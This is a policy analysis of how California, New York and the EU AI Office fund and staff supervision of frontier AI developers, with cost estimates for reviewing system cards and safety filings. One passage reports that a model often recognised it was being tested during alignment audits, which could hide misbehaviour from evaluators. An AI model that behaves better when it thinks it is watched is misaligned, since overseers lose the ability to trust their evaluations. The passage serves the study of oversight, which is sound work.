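According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the administration expected the department to review the definitions, assess the technical and social risks of frontier models to Californians, follow federal and international standards, and consult academics, companies, civil society and other public bodies. The department would put all this into an annual report. The new manager would also be the main contact for Emergency Services, the attorney general and the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the department.

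The law requires less work than the budget request describes, and one person could more easily do it. The department must consider recent evidence and recommend changes to the definitions, but the law does not clearly require a separate assessment of the risks to the state.

The post is for an "Information Technology Manager II", a general grade for managers in state IT. The same agenda has a post one grade lower to manage technology purchasing. The title therefore does not show whether the manager will know anything about training AI models. The one-time $360,000 could pay for that expertise for the first report. At $300 an hour, a plausible rate for a specialist consultant, it would buy 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's full-time work. The department has no such money for the second report.

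The deadline is also tight. The budget request listed June 2027 as the date of the first report, which would have left time to hire the manager to write it. The administration later told Senate staff that this was a typing error and that the report would arrive by 1 January, six months after the money became available. If the department follows the hiring calendar it used for its purchasing team, the manager might not start until most of the report is finished.

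#### What the department has to work out

The first step is to find out how much computing power current models used. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. Companies often keep secret how much they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as how many chips a company owns and how long it trained a model.

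Public estimates of training compute can be wrong. On 4 December 2026, four weeks before the department's deadline, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A state official relying on those estimates could have thought SB 53 covered models it did not.

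The second step is to check whether the threshold still separates the most capable models from the rest. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2028 would be as capable as one that needed 8 × 10^26 in 2025. The law would cover only the older model.

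#### What follows for the law's coverage

Most of SB 53's duties apply to frontier models, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold. A company might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, a more capable one with 6 × 10^25. It would have to publish a report on the first but not the second, even if the second posed the greater risk. If it published a report on the second anyway and made a false claim about biological risk, the attorney general might not be able to sue under SB 53, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also tied to frontier models. In the EU, the second model would still be presumed to pose systemic risk, since its training compute is six times the European threshold.

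SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that "most" of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it, so Anthropic has probably trained others above it and would still need a safety framework. The larger gap is that a new company using efficient methods from the start could build a model near the frontier without ever crossing the threshold, and the law would not apply to it.

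Kaplan's figures do not show that other developers are in the same position, or that Anthropic will stop publishing system cards. Anthropic has other reasons to publish them, including its commitments in Europe. A model with a smaller training run is also not necessarily safer, since some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

#### Choosing a better definition

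Lowering the threshold to 10^25, in line with the EU, would bring most of the missing models back under the law. If efficiency doubled every year, though, the change would offset only a little over three years of progress. It would also bring in more companies. The $500 million revenue test would exempt small ones from most duties, but they would still have to report critical safety incidents to the two people at Emergency Services.

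A definition based on what a model can do would track the risk more closely. For example, the law could cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of hacking or biological knowledge. But SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A developer can predict the size of a training run before it starts, but it learns what a model can do only after testing it. The state would also need people to choose the tests and judge whether the developer had run them properly, and the budget did not clearly provide for them.

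The computing threshold is also hard to verify. SB 53 does not give the Department of Technology power to demand training records, so it can't check a developer's claim that a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The department would have to rely on estimates like those Kaplan called too high, or on the companies' own statements.

One well-chosen manager could still write a useful first report. The main evidence is public, many people at California's universities understand it, and Kaplan has supplied a fact that outsiders lacked. The department could reasonably recommend a lower threshold, a list of alternatives, and a power to request training figures. It would be much harder for one person to also assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state, as the administration proposed, because that would mean judging the developers' own evaluations.

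Any change to the definition that the department recommends in its first report would require a new law, because the department can only advise the Legislature. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and by then the 10^26 threshold would have been in force for two years.

### Larger designs

On the day in August 2025 that it heard SB 53, the Assembly's appropriations committee also considered SB 69, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill would have required the Department of Justice to set up a programme to build its own expertise in AI, with a designated team for legal and policy questions, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The programme was expected to need 28 posts and about $7 million a year, more than three times what the department received for SB 53.

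SB 53 gives the Department of Justice a law to enforce but leaves it to find the expertise it needs. SB 69 would have addressed this weakness, which runs throughout the current arrangement, by building expertise inside the department. Not all of the 28 posts would have been for work on frontier models, since the programme covered AI in general, and some would presumably have gone to lawyers. SB 69 is not among the newly enacted laws for which the department receives money in the 2026–27 budget, and the final agreement contains no funding for its programme.

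A proposed ballot measure called for a state commission to oversee AI, funded by fees on companies, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. Even at $20 million, the commission would have cost about six times as much as the three agencies' work on SB 53. The 2026–27 budget does not fund the commission either.

The fees would have been closer to California's usual practice than SB 53's funding is. The state typically charges an industry enough to cover the cost of regulating it, according to a discussion of firearms fees in the Senate agenda by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 has no such fee.

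One advantage of paying from the General Fund is that the money does not depend on how many developers there are or how well they are doing. Another is that supervisors do not rely on the companies they supervise for funding. The main alternative at Justice, a fund that collects penalties from unfair competition cases, is less secure. Its balance was expected to fall from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, partly because it had lent $280 million to the General Fund. Justice's posts for the law on AI-generated content depend on the penalty fund.

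The disadvantage of using the General Fund is that any expansion has to compete with schools, health care and prisons. The Assembly Budget Committee still projected a deficit of $8.4 billion for 2029–30, so even tiny new requests will probably face resistance. SB 53 costs a little over a thousandth of one percent of the state's General Fund spending in 2026–27, and SB 69 would have added about twice that amount. The Legislature could have paid for the larger programme with a fee, without taking money from anything else, although the companies would have had a reason to oppose it.

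## New York: the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

Unlike California, New York will charge frontier developers the cost of supervising them. The supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. By early December 2026, DIGIT had a $10.4 million appropriation, an open registration portal and a deputy director, who was its first full-time employee. The state does not appear to have named a director, proposed any regulations, or disclosed how many people DIGIT employs or may hire.

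### One office with two origins

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT on 13 January 2026, in her annual policy speech. The office would sit under the Department of Financial Services and enforce a range of AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described its remit as the state's AI and digital technology laws in general. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, welcomed the proposal the same day as a "clear, consistent framework".

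The RAISE Act amendment that Hochul signed ten weeks later also creates an office in the department. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment does not mention DIGIT. It defines the office only as one that implements the Act and reports to the superintendent, who heads the department, so New York could in principle have ended up with two AI offices.

Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul presented DIGIT's first employee in September and that, at that time, developers were to register with his office and report critical safety incidents to it.

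It is less clear how independent DIGIT is. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, told legislators in written testimony in February that it would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (*Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, 2026). For the RAISE Act, the later statute requires the office to report to the superintendent. Asrow may have meant that DIGIT would have its own leadership and money but use the department's lawyers, IT systems and personnel staff.

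DIGIT's remit is wider than frontier AI. Asrow called it a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" and linked it to the governor's work on online safety. Some of its staff may therefore work on matters such as social media, so any figure for the office may cover more than frontier AI supervision.

### Who works there

Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. He does not count as technical staff in the sense used here. A lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write forms and set up confidential channels before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT would still need someone else to judge a developer's claim that its model falls below a threshold for biological risk.

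Gilman probably has help. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That was 50 days after Hochul introduced him. One new official could hardly have built the portal alone in that time, so the department probably lent him staff or paid a contractor. A future count of DIGIT's employees might not include these people.

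A staffing figure is most likely to appear in the governor's next budget, due in January 2027, because New York's budgets normally list the full-time posts in each department. DIGIT's posts could be hard to identify if the budget combines them with the department's others. Vacancy notices on the state's jobs website would show which skills the office is recruiting for, and would indicate its technical capacity better than the number of posts.

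Draft regulations would appear in the *New York State Register*, usually with 60 days for public comment. Regulations that DIGIT proposed in December would therefore not be ready by 1 January unless it adopted them as emergency rules. The office can begin without them because the Act lets it decide what the registration form contains.

#### The attorney general's unit

The attorney general, Letitia James, is building a separate team to bring cases over violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She announced the team, called the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on 17 November. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and said that hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes. James has apparently not published the unit's size or budget.

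ASSET will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), and it will assist investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office. Like DIGIT, it is therefore not a dedicated frontier AI team.

As in California, the lawyers who bring cases depend on another office to spot a weak report. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, but it does not have to pass on any particular one. ASSET could still find some violations on its own in developers' published documents.

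### The appropriation

Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT, and the legislature gave it $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), dated 27 May. The money is for the fiscal year from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, and nothing in the report indicates whether it will recur. It comes to about 2 percent of the department's operating budget, which the report puts at $506 million. (The printed figures do not quite add up. The governor's total of $518.5 million, less the $10.8 million cut, would leave $507.7 million.)

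The Senate did not explain the cut. Legislators may have expected DIGIT to operate for only about half the year. Or they may have expected it to have less work, since the same budget rejected Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information. That plan appears among the department's proposals, and DIGIT would have been a natural place for it.

The report does not include a number of posts for DIGIT, but it does include $1.7 million that legislators added for ten cannabis enforcement staff, or $170,000 each. As a rough estimate, DIGIT's appropriation would pay for about 60 people for a year at that rate, or about 38 at the $275,000 per post that California's Department of Justice received for SB 53. The lower figure is roughly the number of people who work in the EU AI Office's safety unit.

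Both numbers are upper limits. DIGIT also has to pay for software, outside experts and its share of the department's overheads, and some of its staff will work on other laws. The governor introduced its first full-time employee almost six months into the fiscal year, so DIGIT will probably spend much less on salaries by the end of March than the appropriation allows.

New York has $10.4 million for DIGIT, about three times the $3.4 million California has for SB 53. California's money is all for one law and includes the attorney general's lawyers, whereas DIGIT may have several duties and its budget excludes the attorney general's new unit. Even if only half of DIGIT's money went to the RAISE Act, New York would have more for receiving and reviewing frontier developers' filings than California has for all its work on SB 53.

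### Registration

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but a developer meets the requirement by filing the form correctly and paying. The Act does not let DIGIT refuse a registration because it considers a model unsafe.

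Checking the form could still take some work. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, along with anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. A publicly traded one need only list owners of 50 percent or more. Both must also refile whenever the information changes materially, even if two years have not passed. An AI start-up that raises money often might have to refile several times a year, because each new investment can push one shareholder above 5 percent and another below it.

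The department is well prepared for this kind of checking, which requires no knowledge of AI, because it has to know who owns the banks and insurers it regulates. DIGIT must also publish a list of registered developers, which will show for the first time how many companies New York thinks its law covers, and therefore how many will share the cost.

### How the developers will pay

The developers' "pro rata shares" are to cover both direct and indirect costs. The department is used to collecting such payments, since it already recovers most of its expenses from the companies it regulates. The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could divide the costs equally, by total revenue, by revenue from AI, or by some other measure such as the number of frontier models.

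Suppose that administering the Act costs $5 million a year, a little under half of DIGIT's appropriation, and that five large developers register. The companies and revenues below are invented.

| Developer | Total revenue | Revenue from AI | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a technology group | $350 billion | $10 billion | $1 million | $3.5 million | $1 million |
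| B, a technology group | $100 billion | $5 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| C, an AI company | $30 billion | $30 billion | $1 million | $300,000 | $3 million |
| D, a technology group | $19 billion | $4 billion | $1 million | $190,000 | $400,000 |
| E, an AI start-up | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The choice of formula matters most to companies A and C. If the department counted only revenue from AI, company C would pay ten times as much and company A less than a third as much. Total revenue fits the Act best, because the Act's test for a large developer already includes affiliates' revenue. It would also be easier to verify, since companies do not all report AI revenue separately or define it in the same way.

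None of these bills would be a serious burden. Company E's bill under equal shares is the largest relative to revenue, at 0.1%. Even if the department charged the five companies for all of DIGIT's appropriation, each equal share would be only $2.08 million.

Because there are so few companies, their shares are less stable than those of banks or insurers. If company E's revenue fell below $500 million, it would no longer count as a large developer, and the other four would each pay $1.25 million under equal shares. DIGIT's costs would hardly change, because it would have one fewer set of filings to read but would still need the same portal, lawyers and specialists.

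#### Which costs count

The department can charge developers only for administering the RAISE Act, so it has to separate that work from DIGIT's other duties. If an official who costs $200,000 a year spends 60 percent of her time on the Act, the developers owe $120,000 and the state must find the other $80,000 elsewhere. Indirect costs, such as rent and IT support, are harder to divide, and companies have an incentive to dispute them. DIGIT will probably need careful records of how its staff spend their time.

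The Act takes effect only in January 2027, so until the department can collect charges, it must pay Gilman's salary and the cost of the portal from another source. The Senate's budget report does not identify that source, and the Act does not specify whether later charges may cover costs from 2026.

The $1,000-a-day penalty for refusing to register adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than an equal share in the example. But DIGIT could also demand an amount equal to the unpaid assessment, so refusing would cost more than paying. The attorney general could probably also sue over the missing document.

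#### Compared with general taxation

New York can enlarge its office more easily than California because companies, not taxpayers, fund it. Hiring ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which would raise each company's equal share by $600,000. California would have to pay for the same hires from its General Fund.

DIGIT still depends on the legislature despite the charge, because a New York agency generally needs an appropriation before it can spend money, even money it has collected from industry. Legislators halved the governor's request for DIGIT two months after she signed the law that makes developers pay the charge. The charge weakens the argument that a larger office would be too expensive for taxpayers, but legislators can still limit its budget for other reasons.

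Relying on assessments also exposes the office to a risk that California's posts do not face. As Spangler noted, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court suspended the RAISE Act, New York might be unable to collect the assessments. California's posts are funded by taxes and would keep that funding even if a court suspended SB 53.

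The RAISE Act reduces the risk that the supervisor will go easy on the companies that pay it, because payment is compulsory and a developer cannot choose a different supervisor or negotiate its own fee. The companies' best chance of influence is to lobby for a smaller appropriation, which they could also do in California.

### The case for the Department of Financial Services

The department was not an obvious choice to supervise AI developers. Its strongest argument is that it has built specialist teams before. Asrow, who joined in 2022 to lead the division that licenses and supervises virtual currency companies, the Research and Innovation Division, testified in February that the department had tripled its virtual currency staff over four years. She said it had also expanded its Insurance Frauds Bureau by 28 percent in six months, after hiring new leaders and specialists.

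The agency head gave these figures to the legislators who fund her department, and both are growth rates without a starting number. A team that tripled might have grown from 10 people to 30 or from 40 to 120. The fraud bureau's increase was also part of what Asrow called "rebuilding", so some of the new staff may have filled old gaps. Even so, both examples show that the department can recruit specialists within New York's civil service, which a new agency would still have to learn to do.

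DIGIT is starting from a much lower base. Tripling over four years means growing about 32 percent a year. If DIGIT had ten people in January 2027, at that rate it would have 13 a year later and 30 by January 2031. The fraud bureau's faster rate would still produce only 16 people after one year. DIGIT's capacity in 2027 will therefore depend more on its first round of hiring than on the department's record of expansion.

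#### Virtual currency as a precedent

Virtual currency is the closer comparison because it was also a new technology that companies understood far better than the state did. Under Asrow, the team issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions, which suggests its recruits could do the work.

But much of that work resembled what the department already did. An examiner who has checked a bank's money laundering controls, or whether it holds customers' money safely, can learn to check the same things at a cryptocurrency exchange. Judging whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens has no real counterpart in banking or insurance, so the department would have few experienced people to train new hires or even interview candidates.

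The department can license and examine virtual currency companies. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT registers developers and reads what they send, but has no general power to inspect them or test their models. It could use its rulemaking power to ask for more documents, including the safety frameworks themselves and information about what happened after an incident. Skilled reviewers would then have more to work with, but they still could not examine a developer as the department examines a bank.

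#### What the department already knows about AI

The department's experience with AI mostly concerns companies that use it. In 2024, Asrow developed guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, AI in customer service at virtual currency companies, and the cybersecurity risks AI creates. At the end of 2025, she introduced the department's first policy on its own use of AI. The department has also flagged the launch of powerful new models as a reason for banks and insurers to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. All of this work involves judging whether a company or agency manages AI sensibly, which staff can do without knowing how to evaluate a frontier model.

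Cybersecurity is the main exception. The department has a cybersecurity regulation for financial companies and finished phasing in a stricter version in November 2025. The people who enforce it could probably assess how well a developer protects its model weights, which a safety framework must cover. They could also help DIGIT protect the confidential summaries it receives.

The department is strongest at receiving filings. Its online system, DFS Connect, handles insurers' filings and licence renewals, and in February it began handling examinations of banks and virtual currency companies. Asrow did not mention plans to use it for AI developers, but the department has staff who know how to run such a system.

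Financial regulators also have a platform that could carry confidential AI safety reports securely between states, as Narayan argued in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Sharing could therefore make small offices more useful, since a specialist in one state could assess a developer's methods for both. It would not help much until at least one of the two states had hired such a specialist.

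#### The alternatives

The department was a reasonable choice for the office because the Act takes effect nine months after Hochul signed the amendment. A new agency could have chosen its staff and culture without inheriting those of a financial regulator, but it would have spent its first year setting up payroll and computer systems. The attorney general's office has investigators and can sue, but it too would have needed to recruit model evaluators.

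The main risk is that DIGIT will stay small and administrative inside an organisation with other priorities. Most of Asrow's testimony was about insurance and consumer finance, and a superintendent under pressure over the price of car insurance may have little time for model evaluations. The separate charge on developers partly protects DIGIT, because the department cannot properly bill AI companies for work on insurance.

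The office's work may soon become harder under a proposed successor law, which would let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul has not necessarily endorsed the plan, but AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address, according to Wilson's *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (2026).

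Licensing auditors would suit the department better than testing models itself, because the auditors would supply much of the technical labour and the department has long experience of licensing. It would still need a few people who understood model evaluations well enough to refuse a licence to a bad auditor.

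## The work created by one model release and by a year of filings

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply and pass a check. For a supervisor, the two are probably one release with one set of documents.

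### Documents from one release

| Document | Who receives it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The public; it can serve as California's transparency report | about 210 pages (assumed from the previous card) |
| Model Report, with sample outputs and any outside evaluators' reports | EU AI Office | confidential |
| Revised safety framework, if the developer changes it | EU AI Office and the public | varies |
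| Next internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services; from 2027 also New York's DIGIT | confidential |
| Technical documentation | EU AI Office, on request | confidential |

The 210-page assumption comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which appeared ten weeks earlier and has much the same structure. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, so the assumption could easily be too low.

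A reviewer concerned only with catastrophic risk can skip much of the card. In the 5.1 version, the sections on catastrophic-risk thresholds, cybersecurity, misuse of AI agents and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) fill 107 pages, and another 67 cover ordinary capabilities and the model's own welfare. The biology evaluations, which support one of the most serious claims in the document, fill only 16 pages.

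The card also relies on other documents. Its section on alignment risk updates Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which has at least 83 pages and was published with redactions. The Risk Report lists changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone checking whether the model crossed a threshold therefore has to establish which version of the threshold applied.

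Anthropic wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under both SB 53 and the European code. Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy do not necessarily carry over to it. Nothing in the announcement of 5.2 suggests that the release changed either framework.

System cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview a day after publication, removing a quotation that came from a different model and revising an outside group's findings. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, fixing figures that named the wrong version of the model. These are small errors, but a supervisor who might later argue that a statement was misleading has to keep a copy of each version.

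#### What each supervisor gets

The EU AI Office receives the most documents. Providers submit them through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission, and must give the office their technical documentation if it asks. National authorities can also ask the office to request information for them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so some of its requests may originate with those authorities.

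California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives nothing on the day a model is released. The next internal-use summary Anthropic sends it should cover the new model if Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk of using that model internally. Developers and members of the public file through a portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes on the page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. This suggests that the centre's staff are involved in handling the filings.

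The summaries matter because a company can use a model for months before releasing it. An early version of Mythos 5.2 existed by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the public could read its system card.

California's attorney general and Department of Technology receive no filing when a developer releases a model, though both may need the system card. New York's law was not yet in force in November.

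### Three claims a reviewer would need to check

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk. In the 5.1 card, it describes CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Part of the evidence for this judgment is an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths.

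The results are mixed, at least in the passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a commentator who reads most of these cards. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.

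A reviewer would want the teams' reports, the scoring guide, and the score that would have counted as crossing the threshold, which Mowshowitz also asked for. The time savings are people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, so the reviewer should ask whether any team tried the task without it. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools. If that lowered their scores, the exercise understates what the model could do for a better-equipped group.

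The second claim is about AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross its threshold for automating AI research and development, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have concluded the opposite. He cites a report that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had published days earlier. It estimated that AI was making this work at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had relied on the absence of a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

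If the test for 5.2 was similar, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 can't settle it. Suppose a research team that used to finish 10 projects a quarter now finishes 19, but also has twice as many chips. To work out how much of the gain came from AI and how much from the chips, the reviewer needs internal records on projects, staff and computing, and another benchmark would help very little.

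The card does include a separate outside check of this claim. METR (2026) based it on an early version of the model, access through an API (a way to run the model from other software) and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR refers readers to its own newer report, which draws on far more internal information, so a supervisor who read only the system card would have the weaker evidence.

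The third claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low. This claim rests partly on an automated audit, in which Anthropic puts the model in many simulated situations and looks for bad behaviour. But the model often notices that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

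Suppose the audit found bad behaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, and the model never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test. All the bad behaviour would then come from the other 57 percent, where the rate would be 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75 percent. The gap between the two rates would be larger if the situations the model recognises as tests are also the ones in which it would otherwise behave worst. It would be zero if awareness made no difference to the model's behaviour.

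Cheema complains that readers of the card have almost no way to tell which of these cases applies, because Anthropic did not estimate how much awareness of testing changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reviewer would need the transcripts, the instructions for the AI judge that scored them, and ideally a rerun with that awareness suppressed. Only the rerun requires access to the model's internals, but it is probably the most informative.

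Clear scores can also need this kind of judgement. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic may well be right, but a reviewer working from a checklist could not judge whether it was.

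### The EU's information requests

As well as waiting for Model Reports, the AI Office sent formal requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026. Forkast's *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (2026) gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

Forkast also reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, traces the news to the Commission's midday press briefing on 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published that afternoon, mentioned "dozens" of companies in its headline. The number is therefore plausible, but only press reports have made it public.

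Most of the Commission's own statements are remarks by Virkkunen, its executive vice-president. She told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

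The requests had two tracks, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency, so not all 30 count as frontier safety work. Euractiv described a very large number of copyright requests, and TIC's en la Web reported that these were aimed especially at providers that had skipped the office's voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. Only providers of systemic-risk models got the extra questions on evaluating and reducing risk.

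Voluntary disclosure can create work as well as save it. The office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about two security incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny, relaying a Euronews report. Someone had to read those documents closely enough to see what was missing, draft questions, and then read the answers. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and each will bring in more material.

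### An estimate for a full year

No public figures exist for most of what a yearly estimate needs, so the one below relies heavily on assumptions. It is meant to show the rough scale of the work and where the pressure falls. The main assumptions are:

- Twelve developers have systemic-risk models in the EU, and five are large frontier developers under the state laws. New York's public register should improve on the second number in 2027.
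- The five large developers make six releases a year each, and the other seven in the EU make two each. That gives 30 releases for the states and 44 for the EU.
- Each large developer sends an internal-use summary every three months, so a state receives 20 a year.
- The EU receives 12 incident reports a year and California 6.
- A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, or 200 eight-hour days, and spends half of that on filings. The rest goes on guidance, meetings, management and training.

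Anthropic alone made at least eight releases in 2026, more than the figure of six a year. It published dated system cards in April, June, September (twice) and November. It also introduced Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page indicates that Fable 5 was the first of the company's fifth generation of models; if so, those three must have come after June. Other developers probably release fewer. The number on sale in Europe is uncertain because, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission declined to say which versions are available there.

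#### Hours per document

The estimate uses three levels of review, each including the one before. At the first, someone reads the document and writes a short note. At the second, specialists check its main claims against the underlying evidence. At the third, they repeat one test.

A person who reads ten pages an hour needs about 20 hours for a 210-page system card. The EU figure is 40 hours because the office also has the Model Report to read. These estimates may be too high, since many other developers' cards are shorter.

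For the second depth, the estimate includes 40 hours, or one week of a specialist's time, for each of the four systemic risks in the European code: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That adds 160 hours per release.

The estimate for the third depth, repeating a test, is based roughly on two METR reviews. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to run a small number of tests on AI research ability, alongside 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks in the same length of time. Ten business days is 80 hours per person, so repeating a test adds 160 hours, assuming two people. The true figure could be quite different, because the length of an access period does not show how many people worked or for how long. METR was also not trying to verify that Anthropic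 had complied with any particular threshold.

#### The EU AI Office

The hours in the first four rows are for one document. The totals multiply them by the number of documents.

| Document | Per year | Reading | Checking evidence | Repeating a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report and system card | 44 | 40 | 200 | 360 |
| Revised safety framework | 12 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Incident report | 12 | 8 | 80 | 160 |
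| Reply to an information request on safety | 12 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| **Total hours** | | **2,240** | **11,200** | **19,200** |

The largest item is the releases. Checking them takes 44 × 200 = 8,800 hours, out of a total of 11,200.

The office's safety unit has about 40 people, of whom at least 21 probably have technical backgrounds. If those 21 spend half their time on filings, they can supply 21 × 1,600 × 0.5 = 16,800 hours. Reading everything would take 13 percent of that, checking the evidence 67 percent, and repeating one test per release 114 percent. Repeating a test for all four risks would take 40,320 hours, or 2.4 times what is available.

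The EU can probably do a serious review of the documents for most releases, but it can test only some of the models. This is better than complaints about the office's size might suggest, but it depends on the 21 people having the right skills. Their backgrounds are mostly in cybersecurity.

Checking the biology claims alone would take 44 × 40 = 1,760 hours, or about two biologists at half time. Repeating a biology test for every release as well would take 8,800 hours, or 11 people at half time. The unit could have spare hours overall but no biologist free to read a virology protocol.

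#### California and New York

| Document | Per year | Reading | Checking evidence | Repeating a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 30 | 20 | 180 | 340 |
| Revised safety framework | 5 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Internal-use summary | 20 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Incident report | 6 | 8 | 80 | 160 |
| **Total hours** | | **808** | **6,880** | **12,160** |

California's Office of Emergency Services has two authorised positions for SB 53. If both are filled, they provide 1,600 hours on the same assumptions. Staff could read everything in about half that time, but checking the evidence would take more than four times as long as they have, and repeating tests would take nearly eight times the available hours.

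The law doesn't require most of this work. If staff ignored the published documents and dealt only with internal-use summaries and incident reports, reading would take 128 hours and checking 1,280, or 80 percent of their time. Two people could manage that, but the checking figure is hypothetical because the office can't demand the underlying evidence and may have nobody who could judge it.

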